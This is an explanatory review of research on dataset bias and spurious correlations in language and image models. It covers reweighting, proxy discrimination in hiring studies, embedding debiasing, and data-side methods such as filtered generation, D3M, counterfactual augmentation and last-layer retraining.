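The results support the claim that weights can still matter after a model fits all its training data, but the gains are modest. With the usual weights, the new loss did no better on cats and dogs than unweighted cross-entropy. Early stopping with cross-entropy achieved most of the improvement on cats and dogs, and on CelebA it improved results more than the new loss alone. The new loss is therefore mainly useful to developers who need to train past the early-stopping point.

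Discarding examples also remained competitive. After further tuning, the new loss raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 43.1% to 53.3%. Training with cross-entropy on 33 images per group gave 72.1%, although results varied widely between runs (the standard error was 8.6 points). Wang and colleagues note that their loss doesn't directly target the worst group.

Strong regularisation is another option. Sagawa and colleagues increased the L2 penalty for their CelebA network from 0.0001 to 0.1. The large reweighted models no longer fitted all the training data, and their worst-group accuracy improved, although their average accuracy fell somewhat. A small model still had the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps in some easy tasks, but they cite earlier benchmark studies in which reweighting methods with early stopping rarely did significantly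 better than ordinary training on realistic data.

### Does this apply to language models?

The theory describes training that continues long after a model fits all its data, but developers usually stop training language models much sooner. In pretraining, a model typically trains on most of its text only once or a few times. The same words can also continue in several ways, so no model can predict every next word with certainty. Xu and colleagues' result for data that can't be separated suggests that weights should keep some influence in this case, although they proved it only for linear classifiers.

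Fine-tuning is closer to the setting the theory describes, because the datasets are small enough for a large model to fit. Byrd and Lipton tested this by training BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, to classify whether two sentences meant the same thing. The effect of the class weights faded here too. With the most extreme weights, however, the share of pairs that BERT classified as paraphrases took more than 100 passes through the training data to stabilise, whereas developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four passes.

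This suggests that weights still matter in a normal fine-tuning run. The number of passes may be different for current models, which are much larger and may fit the data sooner. The experiment also used plain gradient descent with a relatively high learning rate instead of the optimiser that developers normally use with BERT.

Serrano and colleagues' RoBERTa experiment, which used 15 passes at a low learning rate, lies between these cases. They mention the limits of reweighting found by Byrd and Lipton and by Zhai and colleagues. The main text of their paper doesn't report training accuracy or how the bias changed during training, so it is only an inference that the same mechanism helped the bias survive.

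Their results count against the strongest version of that inference. All their weights were positive, so if the weights had lost all influence, the reweighted models should have been as biased as the originals, apart from differences between random seeds. But the evidence of bias on SNLI was clearly weaker after reweighting, so the weights still had an effect after 15 passes, though it may have begun to fade.

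Researchers could check this by measuring the performance gap between usual and unusual examples after every training pass. If the weights were losing their influence, the gap in the reweighted models should grow late in training and approach the gap in the original models. If word pairs were responsible, researchers would have no particular reason to expect the gaps to converge.

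## Do models recover gender, race and other social attributes from untargeted words?

Correlations like the one between "nobody" and contradiction matter more when a model helps to choose job applicants or award grants. Developers who want such a model to ignore gender or race often delete names, pronouns and other explicit mentions from the text. Tschantz (2022) calls this approach "blindness" in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* and notes that few researchers favour it. One reason is that other words can act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about gender or race. For example, an applicant's college, hobby or second language may reveal almost as much about these attributes as a name.

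### Predicting occupations from biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) introduced the occupation task that Steed and colleagues later used, and measured the effect of deleting names and pronouns. They collected 397,340 online biographies by searching a web archive for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The occupations ranged in size from professors, with 118,400 biographies, to rappers, with 1,406. They then removed the first sentence of each biography and trained classifiers on the rest.

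De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three types of classifier, each once on the full text of the biographies and once on "scrubbed" text, from which they had deleted the person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mr". The simplest type recorded which words a biography contained, another averaged the embeddings of those words, and the third was a neural network that read the words in order.

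For each occupation, they compared how often the classifier labelled women and men correctly. With the full text, the simplest classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would find a smaller share of women than the profession contains.

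Repeated use would make the imbalance worse. If five classifiers with these error rates each chose from the previous one's correct matches, the share of women would fall from 14.6% to about 4%. The imbalance also grew over time in a similar simulation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which let the gap change with the share of women.

Scrubbing the text reduced the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly the same. However, large gaps remained in some occupations, and classifiers still tended to do worse on the less common gender in an occupation. The table shows the correlation between the gender gap and the share of women across the 28 occupations.

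| Classifier | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text | Accuracy at guessing gender from scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words present | 0.85 | 0.74 | 65.5% |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | Not given |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 68.2% |

The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from the scrubbed biography. They used 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations, so knowing the occupation would not help and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

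The words that revealed gender most reliably were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". A longer list of deletions would have caught these obvious words, so some of the remaining bias may come from incomplete scrubbing. But the researchers also plotted every word's correlation with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible. They compare the problem to orchestra auditions, where candidates play behind a curtain but the sound of their shoes can still reveal their gender.

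Another result shows why scrubbing the labelled data may not be enough. The biographies used to train one neural network had been scrubbed of the word "she", yet when the word appeared in the test data, that network gave it more weight than the network trained on full text did. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the scrubbed network's word embeddings, which were trained on a large collection of web text that still contained pronouns.

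### Decoding an attribute, using it and treating groups unequally

Discussions of bias often confuse three findings. An attribute is decodable if a separate classifier can predict it from the text or a model's internal representation of it. A model uses the attribute if changing the words that signal it would change the model's output. A model's decisions are unequal if one group does worse than another.

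A model can encode gender without using it for a particular decision. It can also use gender without treating groups unequally. In *Bias in Bios*, for example, the network trained on scrubbed text gave weight to the word "women" even in occupations with almost no gender gap.

Unequal decisions don't prove that a model uses gender, either. Suppose female surgeons wrote more about research and male surgeons more about operations. A classifier that relied only on descriptions of operations would miss more of the women, even if it had no representation of gender. Those women would be just as badly off as if the model had used gender, but removing gender from the model wouldn't help them. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention different specialisations as a possible cause of the gaps.

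De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether the classifiers used explicit gender words by removing first names from the test biographies and swapping male and female pronouns and titles. This changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies with the simplest classifier, 12.2% with averaged embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network. The simplest classifier had mislabelled some female surgeons as professors or physicians, but it labelled them correctly once their biographies used male pronouns.

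The researchers have weaker evidence that the classifiers used proxies after scrubbing. The neural network gives each word an attention weight, which affects how much the word contributes to the prediction. The weight on "women" was larger in the network trained without pronouns, which suggests that this network was partly using the word in place of pronouns. But a large attention weight doesn't show that removing the word would change the prediction, and the researchers didn't do a swap test for proxies.

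Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, studied only whether gender could be decoded from word embeddings after two methods of removing it. Both methods use a "gender direction", roughly the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she", and treat a word as biased if its embedding points towards either end. One method, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, removes the component along this direction from the finished embeddings of words that are not gendered by definition. The other, by Zhao and colleagues, trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which developers can then drop.

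A short calculation shows why the first method leaves so much behind. If d is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the method replaces a word's embedding w with w − (w·d)d. The similarity between two words w and v then changes from w·v to

w·v − (w·d)(v·d)

Suppose two words have a similarity of 0.50 and each has a gender component of 0.2. Removing that component lowers their similarity to 0.46, or about 0.48 after rescaling both embeddings to length 1. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

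Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias and sorted them into two clusters, using an algorithm that was given no gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested whether it could predict the original bias of 4,000 others. The table shows how often the clusters and predictions matched the words' original bias.

| Test | Bolukbasi method, before | After | Zhao method, before | After |
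|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words into two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Predicting the bias of new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that these methods mostly hide gender bias. The tests used only the most strongly gendered words, so accuracy would probably be lower for ordinary vocabulary. They suggest that a résumé classifier could use such words to favour men without explicit information about gender, but they didn't train one.

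Newer models can also retain gender information after debiasing appears to have worked. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used the biographies from *Bias in Bios* to measure how easily a classifier could extract gender from BERT, RoBERTa and other models that turn text into embeddings. Gender was easiest to extract from the final layer, whose output other systems normally use. Some debiasing methods reduced the bias in a model's predictions but made gender easier to extract from its internal representations.

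Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define a model as biased if gender is much easier to extract from it than from an untrained model of the same design. By that definition, a model could be biased and still make the same decisions about men and women. They argue that gender information matters because a system that matches résumés to jobs could use it. That concern is reasonable, but it is not evidence that such systems use it.

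### Amazon's abandoned hiring tool

A well-known example of proxies in hiring comes from a news report by Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. Five people familiar with the project told Reuters that Amazon had begun building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Its developers trained 500 models on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

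According to these sources, the system penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to these terms, but the sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. One person said the system also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

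This account fits the research on proxies well, but nobody outside Amazon has been able to check the mechanism. Dastin relied on anonymous sources and gives no measurements of how much any word affected a rating. Dastin also doesn't say whether the preference for "executed" and "captured" appeared before or after Amazon neutralised the other terms. The sources described a risk that new proxies would replace the old ones, but readers sometimes take this as proof that the replacement happened.

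Bias may not have been Amazon's main reason for ending the project. The models often recommended unqualified people, and the sources said the results were almost random. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

### Hobbies, languages and names in tests of large language models

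Researchers can test current models more directly by giving them résumés that differ only in a possible proxy. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 large language models this way, using 100 job descriptions from Singapore. For each job, the researchers had a language model write a résumé without a name or other identifying details. They made 40 versions of it by adding a section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each version was meant to suggest a man or a woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. A Malay candidate might have volunteered at a mosque, and a female candidate might list baking as a hobby.

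All 18 models could identify the intended groups from these details. Their F1 scores were 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its guesses that are right. To see which details mattered, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from late 2025, different amounts of information.

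| Details in the résumé | F1 for gender | F1 for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.472 | 0.130 |
| Languages | 0.474 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 | 0.97–0.99 |
| All four | 0.980 | 0.972 |

The languages listed on a résumé were enough to reveal ethnicity, but gender became clear only from a combination of the other details. The table doesn't show that languages were necessary, because every résumé with any details included them. Mosque volunteering or Indian classical dance would presumably also have revealed a lot about ethnicity.

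Tan and colleagues then tested the models' decisions in two ways. In the first, each model chose between a résumé with added details and the original. Averaged over the 18 models, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest win rates was 6.5 percentage points. In the second, the models scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group had a résumé with the top score for the job. The average gap was 6.3 percentage points.

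Even an unbiased model will show some gap between the best and worst of eight groups. With 500 résumés per group, chance would produce a gap of about six points if every comparison were a coin toss. The real comparisons probably vary less than that, because they allow ties and average over both orders of presentation, but the size of the gap is still weak evidence of bias on its own.

The consistent ranking of the groups across models is better evidence. Chinese men had an average rank of 1.32 out of eight in the direct comparisons and 2.25 in the scoring test. Indian candidates ranked lowest in the direct comparisons, with average ranks of about 6.6, and Malay women ranked lowest in the scoring test, at 6.64. This agreement would be very unlikely by chance if the models were independent, but they all received the same five sets of details for each group, so part of it may reflect those details.

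In the paper, a group had a top-scoring résumé for only about 30% of the jobs on average. If a model had ignored the added details, it would have given every version the same score, and the rate would have been 100%. The gap shows that irrelevant details often change a model's scores, but not that the changes depend on ethnicity or gender, since a model's scores could be equally erratic for all groups.

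It is also unclear whether the models chose candidates for their implied ethnicity or for the details themselves, since a robotics club may suggest technical ability. Tan and colleagues respond that the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. They also tested four models on résumés that differed only in the languages listed, and the version associated with Chinese candidates won most often in all four. None of the job descriptions required a particular language, but almost three quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese, so a model might treat Mandarin as useful for dealing with customers or colleagues. That would still leave Malay and Indian candidates worse off because of the languages they list, but it would not mean that the model uses ethnicity itself.

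Asking the models to briefly explain their decisions raised the average gap to 7.2 points in both tests, although the effect varied between models. The experiment used deliberately stereotyped details, so it measures how sensitive models are to strong clues and doesn't estimate discrimination in real hiring. It dates from March 2026 and doesn't cover models released since then.

Names are stronger clues than hobbies, and employers can remove them more easily. Hiring studies have used them for decades. In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, human recruiters gave 50% more callbacks to résumés with White-sounding names than to otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which systems that use embeddings to match résumés to jobs favoured White-associated names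 in 85% of comparisons. This figure measures how often those names came out ahead, not by how much, so tiny differences in score could produce it.

Some score differences are larger. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which tested 400 first names, the model Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. This is one example from many combinations of jobs and groups, and it doesn't fit the usual pattern of bias in favour of men.

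Other recent tests found little or no effect. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender for any model it tested. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) used data from a European freelance marketplace to create artificial candidates whose attributes varied independently. The model it studied gave minimal weight to gender, ethnicity and education.

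Some of this disagreement may come from how openly a test signals the attribute, since models can pass explicit tests of bias and still fail indirect ones. But the studies also used different models, jobs and countries, and nobody seems to have compared explicit attributes with proxies while keeping these the same.

Dialect and style of speech are harder to remove than names or hobbies because they affect the whole text. Tan and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Rao and colleagues in which language models rated Indian interview transcripts lower than British ones. The differences were linked to features of the language, not to explicit mentions of nationality. A developer can delete a line about hobbies, but rewriting an interview in another variety of English could change the meaning of the candidate's answers.

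### Is bias mainly a data problem?

In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurry photographs turned a blurry but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, responded on Twitter that machine learning systems are biased when their data is biased. He wrote that the tool had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system would make everyone look African if trained on a dataset from Senegal. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) describes LeCun's subsequent dispute with Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. Stinson takes LeCun's view to be that developers should fix the dataset.

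Good evidence supports LeCun's claim about the cause. The LSTMs in Serrano and colleagues' experiment learned only from their training data, and the occupation classifiers' errors closely followed the share of women in each occupation. But LeCun's example doesn't show that fixing the data would be enough. A system that made everyone look African would have a new bias, and the example leaves open whether a balanced collection of faces would remove both biases.

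Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues that design choices can amplify the bias in a model's training data. For example, how long a model is trained and whether it is trained with differential privacy, which limits how much it can reveal about any one person in the data, can both affect accuracy for groups with few training examples.

*Bias in Bios* offers some support for this view. The neural network and the classifier that averaged embeddings learned from the same biographies and started from the same pretrained embeddings. Yet swapping the pronouns changed 4.6% of the network's predictions and 12.2% of the other classifier's. The difference must come from how the classifiers work or how the researchers trained them.

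Hooker also makes a practical argument, that resampling or reweighting depends on knowing in advance which sensitive features cause the bias and on having complete labels for the protected attributes and all their proxies. De-Arteaga and colleagues could measure gender gaps only because the original biographies contained pronouns. An employer who deletes all information about gender and keeps no separate record of it can't check whether the deletion worked. Labels for every proxy would be even harder to obtain, since many ordinary words are correlated with gender.

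Developers could balance the protected attribute itself instead of listing its proxies. Steed and colleagues balanced men and women within each occupation, but their pretrained classifier's bias hardly changed. *Bias in the Machine?* (Arriagada-Bruneau, 2026) describes a similar finding by Degelin and colleagues, who studied BERT-based systems that recommend research grants. Bias against Black researchers persisted after the team balanced the data and removed explicit signs of identity. Balancing also led to disproportionately lower recommendations for Asian and Hispanic researchers. It is hard to say how serious these effects were without knowing their size, but they resemble what happened when reweighting single words made word pairs less balanced.

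Stinson argues that people disagree partly because they confuse where bias occurs in a system with who is responsible for it. A biased dataset doesn't show that the people who collected it acted badly, and a model built with good intentions can still be unfair. Bias can enter when developers choose a problem, collect data, design an algorithm, build a model or put it to use.

Her clearest example involves no machine learning. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order but had not yet hired enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait two more weeks for lessons. In US census data, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of White people. The list of names contained no errors to correct, but the school boards could have solved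 the problem by changing the rule and assigning classes at random.

The example shows that a neutral rule applied to accurate data can disadvantage a group. It is less relevant to language models, which learn their rules from data, so changing the data can also change the rule.

Arriagada-Bruneau goes further and objects to treating bias as a defect in one part of a system. Removing race from a dataset may achieve little if postcodes still reflect segregated housing, and the segregation itself isn't a fault in the data or the model. She concludes that organisations can manage bias but never eliminate it. This follows partly from her definition of bias, which includes the social conditions that produce the data, and changing a model can't remove those. A narrower goal, such as equal accuracy for male and female surgeons, may still be achievable, and she accepts that technical fixes remain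 essential for specific harms. Her main practical recommendation is to keep checking a system after release. That would help catch cumulative losses like the one in the surgeon example, where each round of selection leaves fewer women for the next.

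## Does the failure of reweighting show that changing the data cannot work?

No, because reweighting only changes how much each existing example counts, while other changes to the data add new examples or remove harmful ones. Some of these have raised accuracy on test sets designed so that shortcuts fail, including one drawn from SNLI, where reweighting left strong evidence of bias. But the gains are partial, and the studies mostly measured the correlations they were designed to reduce.

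### What the reweighting experiment can support

Serrano and colleagues state their conclusion more broadly in the introduction than at the end of the paper. In the introduction, they write that developers can't treat bias reduction purely as a data problem and that solutions may need to focus on models instead. At the end, they say that reducing bias may not be achievable "by altering existing training data distributions". The narrower version is closer to what they tested, because all their models learned from the original examples under different weights. The broader version also covers newly collected data, but the experiment gives no direct evidence about that.

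Two of their own explanations, that the unusual examples lack variety and that they are of poor quality, suggest that better data could help. A new loss function can't add variety to 13 examples with "nobody".

The experiment also can't show that changing the model would work better. Serrano and colleagues mention two model-side methods, but they kept the rest of the training procedure the same to isolate the effect of the fine-tuning data. That was a sensible design for their question, but it left them with no model-side result to compare with reweighting.

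They didn't add examples because only a machine could write enough text to balance thousands of words, and they worried that machine-written text would contain new giveaway patterns. GPT-4's many hypotheses about swimming in a pool show that this worry was justified. However, one of the papers they cited had already tried to solve this problem by filtering the generated text.

### Generating new examples and filtering them

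Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to write new labelled pairs of premises and hypotheses. To reduce labelling mistakes, they trained it to avoid hypotheses that did not fit the label. They then discarded pairs if a RoBERTa-large classifier gave the label a low probability.

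Next, they applied a filter based on the z-score from Gardner and colleagues' test. The filter covered single words, word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, its length relative to the premise, the overlap between the two sentences, and the predictions of a model given only the hypothesis. It built up a dataset in batches. Before each batch, it listed the features most strongly associated with each label among the examples accepted so far, then rejected any new example with a feature on its own label's list. If "nobody" was on the list for contradiction, for instance, the filter would reject further contradictions containing the word but still accept entailments containing it.

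At first, the filter rejected about 85% of the examples generated from SNLI, because GPT-2 had learned the dataset's spurious correlations. Adding the raw output to SNLI would have strengthened those correlations. Wu and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 further to avoid the features that led to rejection, then filtered its output again. One of the resulting datasets, which combined filtered SNLI examples with filtered new ones, had about 928,000 pairs, compared with 549,000 in SNLI.

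They tested BERT-base, a smaller model than RoBERTa-large, on the full SNLI test set and on SNLI-hard, which contains only the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The last column below is an estimate for the remaining examples, assuming that SNLI-hard makes up a third of the examples, since Gururangan and colleagues' classifier labelled 67% of the test set correctly.

| Training | Full test set | SNLI-hard | Remaining examples (estimate) |
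|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 90.45% | 80.34% | 95% |
| Original data plus filtered new examples | 90.67% | 81.78% | 95% |
| Filtered original data plus filtered new examples | 88.08% | 82.82% | 91% |
| Original data, product of experts | 90.25% | 82.92% | 94% |
| Filtered original and new examples, product of experts | 87.65% | 84.48% | 89% |

Product of experts is a model-side method that trains the main model together with one that relies on the shortcut. These results provide the comparison that the reweighting study lacked. Changing the data and changing the model each raised accuracy on SNLI-hard by about 2.5 points, and doing both raised it by about 4. For this shortcut, then, neither approach made the other unnecessary. (The product-of-experts results come from single runs, and the others are averages over five.)

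By this estimate, filtering both the old and new data cut the accuracy gap between hard and easy examples from 15 points to 8. About two thirds of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the easy examples. Some loss is expected when a model can no longer use clues that usually give the right answer, but it means the smaller gap overstates how much the model improved at the task.

The improvement was larger on HANS, the test set of sentence pairs that share most of their words without one entailing the other. BERT-base's score rose from 54.4% to 67.7% when it was trained on the best version of the MNLI data, although results varied considerably between runs.

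Both tests measure shortcuts that the filter had targeted: word overlap and clues in the hypothesis. Wu and colleagues also ran a broader set of seven robustness tests, on which average accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.4%. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.1% on one test of logical inference but hardly changed on a stress test (69.2% and 69.3%). These results are some evidence that the benefit extended beyond the targeted shortcuts. But Wu and colleagues did not compare usual and unusual examples for individual words, so their models might still have failed Serrano and colleagues' permutation test.

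Larger models gained less. With RoBERTa-large, accuracy rose by 1.5 points on SNLI-hard, 2.9 on HANS and less than one on the two hard versions of MNLI. Larger models may simply depend less on these shortcuts. Or BERT-base may have gained partly because RoBERTa-large was used to filter the generated examples, which would help RoBERTa-large itself less. The new datasets were also much larger than the originals, and the main comparisons don't include a model trained on the same amount of generated data without the debiasing steps.

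The method doesn't need anyone to divide the examples into groups, but developers must list the features to filter. That list included both words and word pairs, and Serrano and colleagues thought debiasing both together was probably not feasible. Generating examples makes this easier because developers can reject a bad example and generate another, whereas reweighting can only use existing examples. However, the filter blocks only the most biased features at each step and doesn't balance all of them.

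### Removing the examples that cause the errors

Another approach doesn't use a list of words. In *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each training example helps or harms the model's performance on particular groups, then removed the harmful examples. They call this method Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M).

A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts how a model would perform on a test example z if it had been trained on a different selection of the data. It gives each training example i a score τ(z)ᵢ and adds up the scores of the examples in the selection D:

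predicted performance on z = Σ τ(z)ᵢ, summed over all i in D

A negative score means the training example makes the model less likely to get z right. Retraining the model without each example would be too slow, so Jain and colleagues estimated the scores from the model's gradients, which show how small changes to its parameters affect its answers. They repeated the estimate with 100 trained models and averaged the results.

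They then averaged the scores within each group of validation examples and combined the groups into one score for each training example:

Aᵢ = Σ exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ exp(ℓ_g), summed over all groups g

Here ℓ_g is the model's loss on group g, so groups with a higher loss count for more. The method removes every example with a negative Aᵢ.

Suppose two groups have losses of 1.0 and 0.2, so they get about 69% and 31% of the weight. A training example that scores −0.3 for the first group and +0.4 for the second has Aᵢ ≈ 0.69 × (−0.3) + 0.31 × 0.4 ≈ −0.08, so the method removes it. A plain average of the two scores would have been positive, and the example would have stayed.

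On MNLI, the groups were the combinations of label and negation word described earlier. The table compares D3M with other methods, including group distributionally robust optimisation, which changes the weight given to each group during training.

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy, MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 67.2% |
| Reweighting the groups | Training and validation | 68.4% |
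| Subsampling the groups | Training and validation | 67.8% |
| D3M | Validation only | 76.0% |
| D3M with inferred groups | None | 75.0% |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Training and validation | 77.7% |

Reweighting the groups improved results by only 1.2 percentage points, but removing selected examples improved them by 8.8, nearly as much as the best method in the comparison. A researcher who had tried only reweighting could easily have concluded that the problem lay in the model rather than in the choice of training examples.

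D3M can also act on shortcuts that nobody has identified. If an example's phrasing or length leads the model to make mistakes on the worst group, the example should get a low score even if its individual words look harmless. But the method chooses examples by their effect on the groups in the validation data, so a shortcut that doesn't affect those groups may remain. The MNLI figures measure performance on the same kinds of groups, so they don't show whether the model still relies on the thousands of words that Serrano and colleagues tried to balance.

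The version without group labels looks for validation examples that depend on unusual parts of the training data. For each label, it finds the main way the examples' scores differ, then treats the 35% at the worse-performing end as a group. This can't work for every possible group. As Jain and colleagues point out, anyone could define a group made up only of a model's mistakes, and the model's accuracy on that group would be zero. The method assumes that the examples in each group developers care about have something in common, which seems to have been true of negation in MNLI.

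The other three datasets were images, so the evidence for text comes from one benchmark. On an image dataset of photographs labelled by age, D3M achieved better worst-group accuracy than ordinary balancing, which removed 2.4 times as many examples. This suggests that much of the data that balancing discards is harmless.

### Swapping gender in the pretraining text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds examples instead. Trhlik and colleagues applied it to the pretraining text of their small models. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender swapped, which made the text about 59% larger.

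They also trained a comparison model on the original text plus an equal number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences. The duplicates reduced bias only slightly, while the gender-swapped copies clearly reduced it. Both slowed language learning by about the same amount at first, and the models trained with swapped copies later came close to the original model's performance. The pattern was similar across four random seeds.

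This method avoids some of the problems with balancing single words. If the text contains "She works as a nurse at the clinic", the copy reads "He works as a nurse at the clinic". Every combination of the remaining words now appears equally often with "she" and "he", so "nurse", "clinic" and the combination of the two don't need to be balanced separately. The human edits that Joshi and He studied lacked this symmetry, because people tended to change the same few kinds of word.

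A swap list has to be complete, though. If it leaves out first names, "Mary" will still appear near "nurse" more often than "John" does, and a model can learn the stereotype from the names. The method also works only for attributes that developers can swap without changing the correct answer. Gender can often be swapped this way, but replacing "nobody" in an NLI hypothesis usually changes the label.

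More varied changes worked better. When Trhlik and colleagues used a language model to randomly change references to race and gender throughout the text, bias fell further and performance improved slightly. But when they had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite toxic sentences in milder language, bias fell surprisingly little, and less than when they deleted the sentences. They suspect that the rewrites introduced Llama's own style and biases. Serrano and colleagues avoided generated data because of the same kind of risk.

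Trhlik and colleagues measured bias with two benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which count how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to an anti-stereotypical one. An unbiased model should choose each half the time. The scores are poor evidence of whether a model can still infer gender from hobbies or occupations, and they correlate only weakly with bias in practical tasks. The models were also too limited for more realistic tests. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using such models to find promising methods, which researchers should then check on larger models.

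### Balanced data with most of the model frozen

Balanced data sometimes works well if training can change only a small part of the model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced one such method, Deep Feature Reweighting, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. It reweights the model's internal features, not its training examples.

In a neural network classifier, many layers turn an input into numbers called features, and a last layer combines these into a score for each label. Kirichenko and colleagues first trained the whole network on the original, unbalanced data. They then froze the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set with equally many examples from each group. They added a penalty to help the new layer ignore irrelevant features, and they averaged the results from ten random balanced samples.

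| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (negation words) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

Training an entire model on a balanced subset of MNLI reached only 68.9% on the worst group. The frozen model probably did better for two reasons. Its features came from the full dataset, including the examples that balancing discards. The last layer also has far fewer parameters than the whole model, which makes it harder to memorise the rare examples while still using the shortcut for the rest. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the new layer worked well only when trained on held-out examples, perhaps because the frozen features already reflected details the model had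 memorised about the original training examples.

Deep Feature Reweighting is therefore hard to classify as purely a data-side or a model-side intervention, because it needs balanced examples but uses them to retrain only some of the model's parameters. Serrano and colleagues trained the whole model on their reweighted data, so they didn't test this combination. A useful follow-up would be to fine-tune RoBERTa-large on the original SNLI data, freeze it, and retrain only the last layer on held-out examples with word-balancing weights.

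The method's success also suggests that a biased model has often learned the genuine features but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues demonstrated this by removing the backgrounds from test images in Waterbirds. A model trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly with the backgrounds present. Without them it scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a model trained on birds with no backgrounds. However, these networks had been pretrained on a large image collection and may have learned to recognise birds there.

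In another experiment, the network was not pretrained, and each image had an easy shortcut in its top half and a harder, genuine feature in its bottom half. When the shortcut agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training examples, a new last layer could still use the genuine feature with high accuracy. When the shortcut was always right, this still worked in two of the three versions of the test. It did not work in the version with the most complex genuine feature, but the network's features still contained some information about that feature.

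Some model-side methods may work in much the same way. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that the gains from group distributionally robust optimisation come mostly from better weights in the last layer rather than better features. If so, training the whole network with a special objective may be unnecessary when a small balanced dataset is available.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, showed a coloured patch on the patient's skin. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, and these became the new worst group. Worst-group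 accuracy therefore rose by about 13 points, less than the 21-point gain on malignant lesions without a patch.

They also examined which parts of the image activated individual features. Some responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch, and the new layer could keep the first kind and drop the second. But it also kept some features that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and switched to the patch when there was one. Reweighting can't separate two signals that the network has combined into one feature. Le and colleagues caution that their method of visualising features may be inaccurate.

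A network may also discard useful information before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore trained the new classifier on features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

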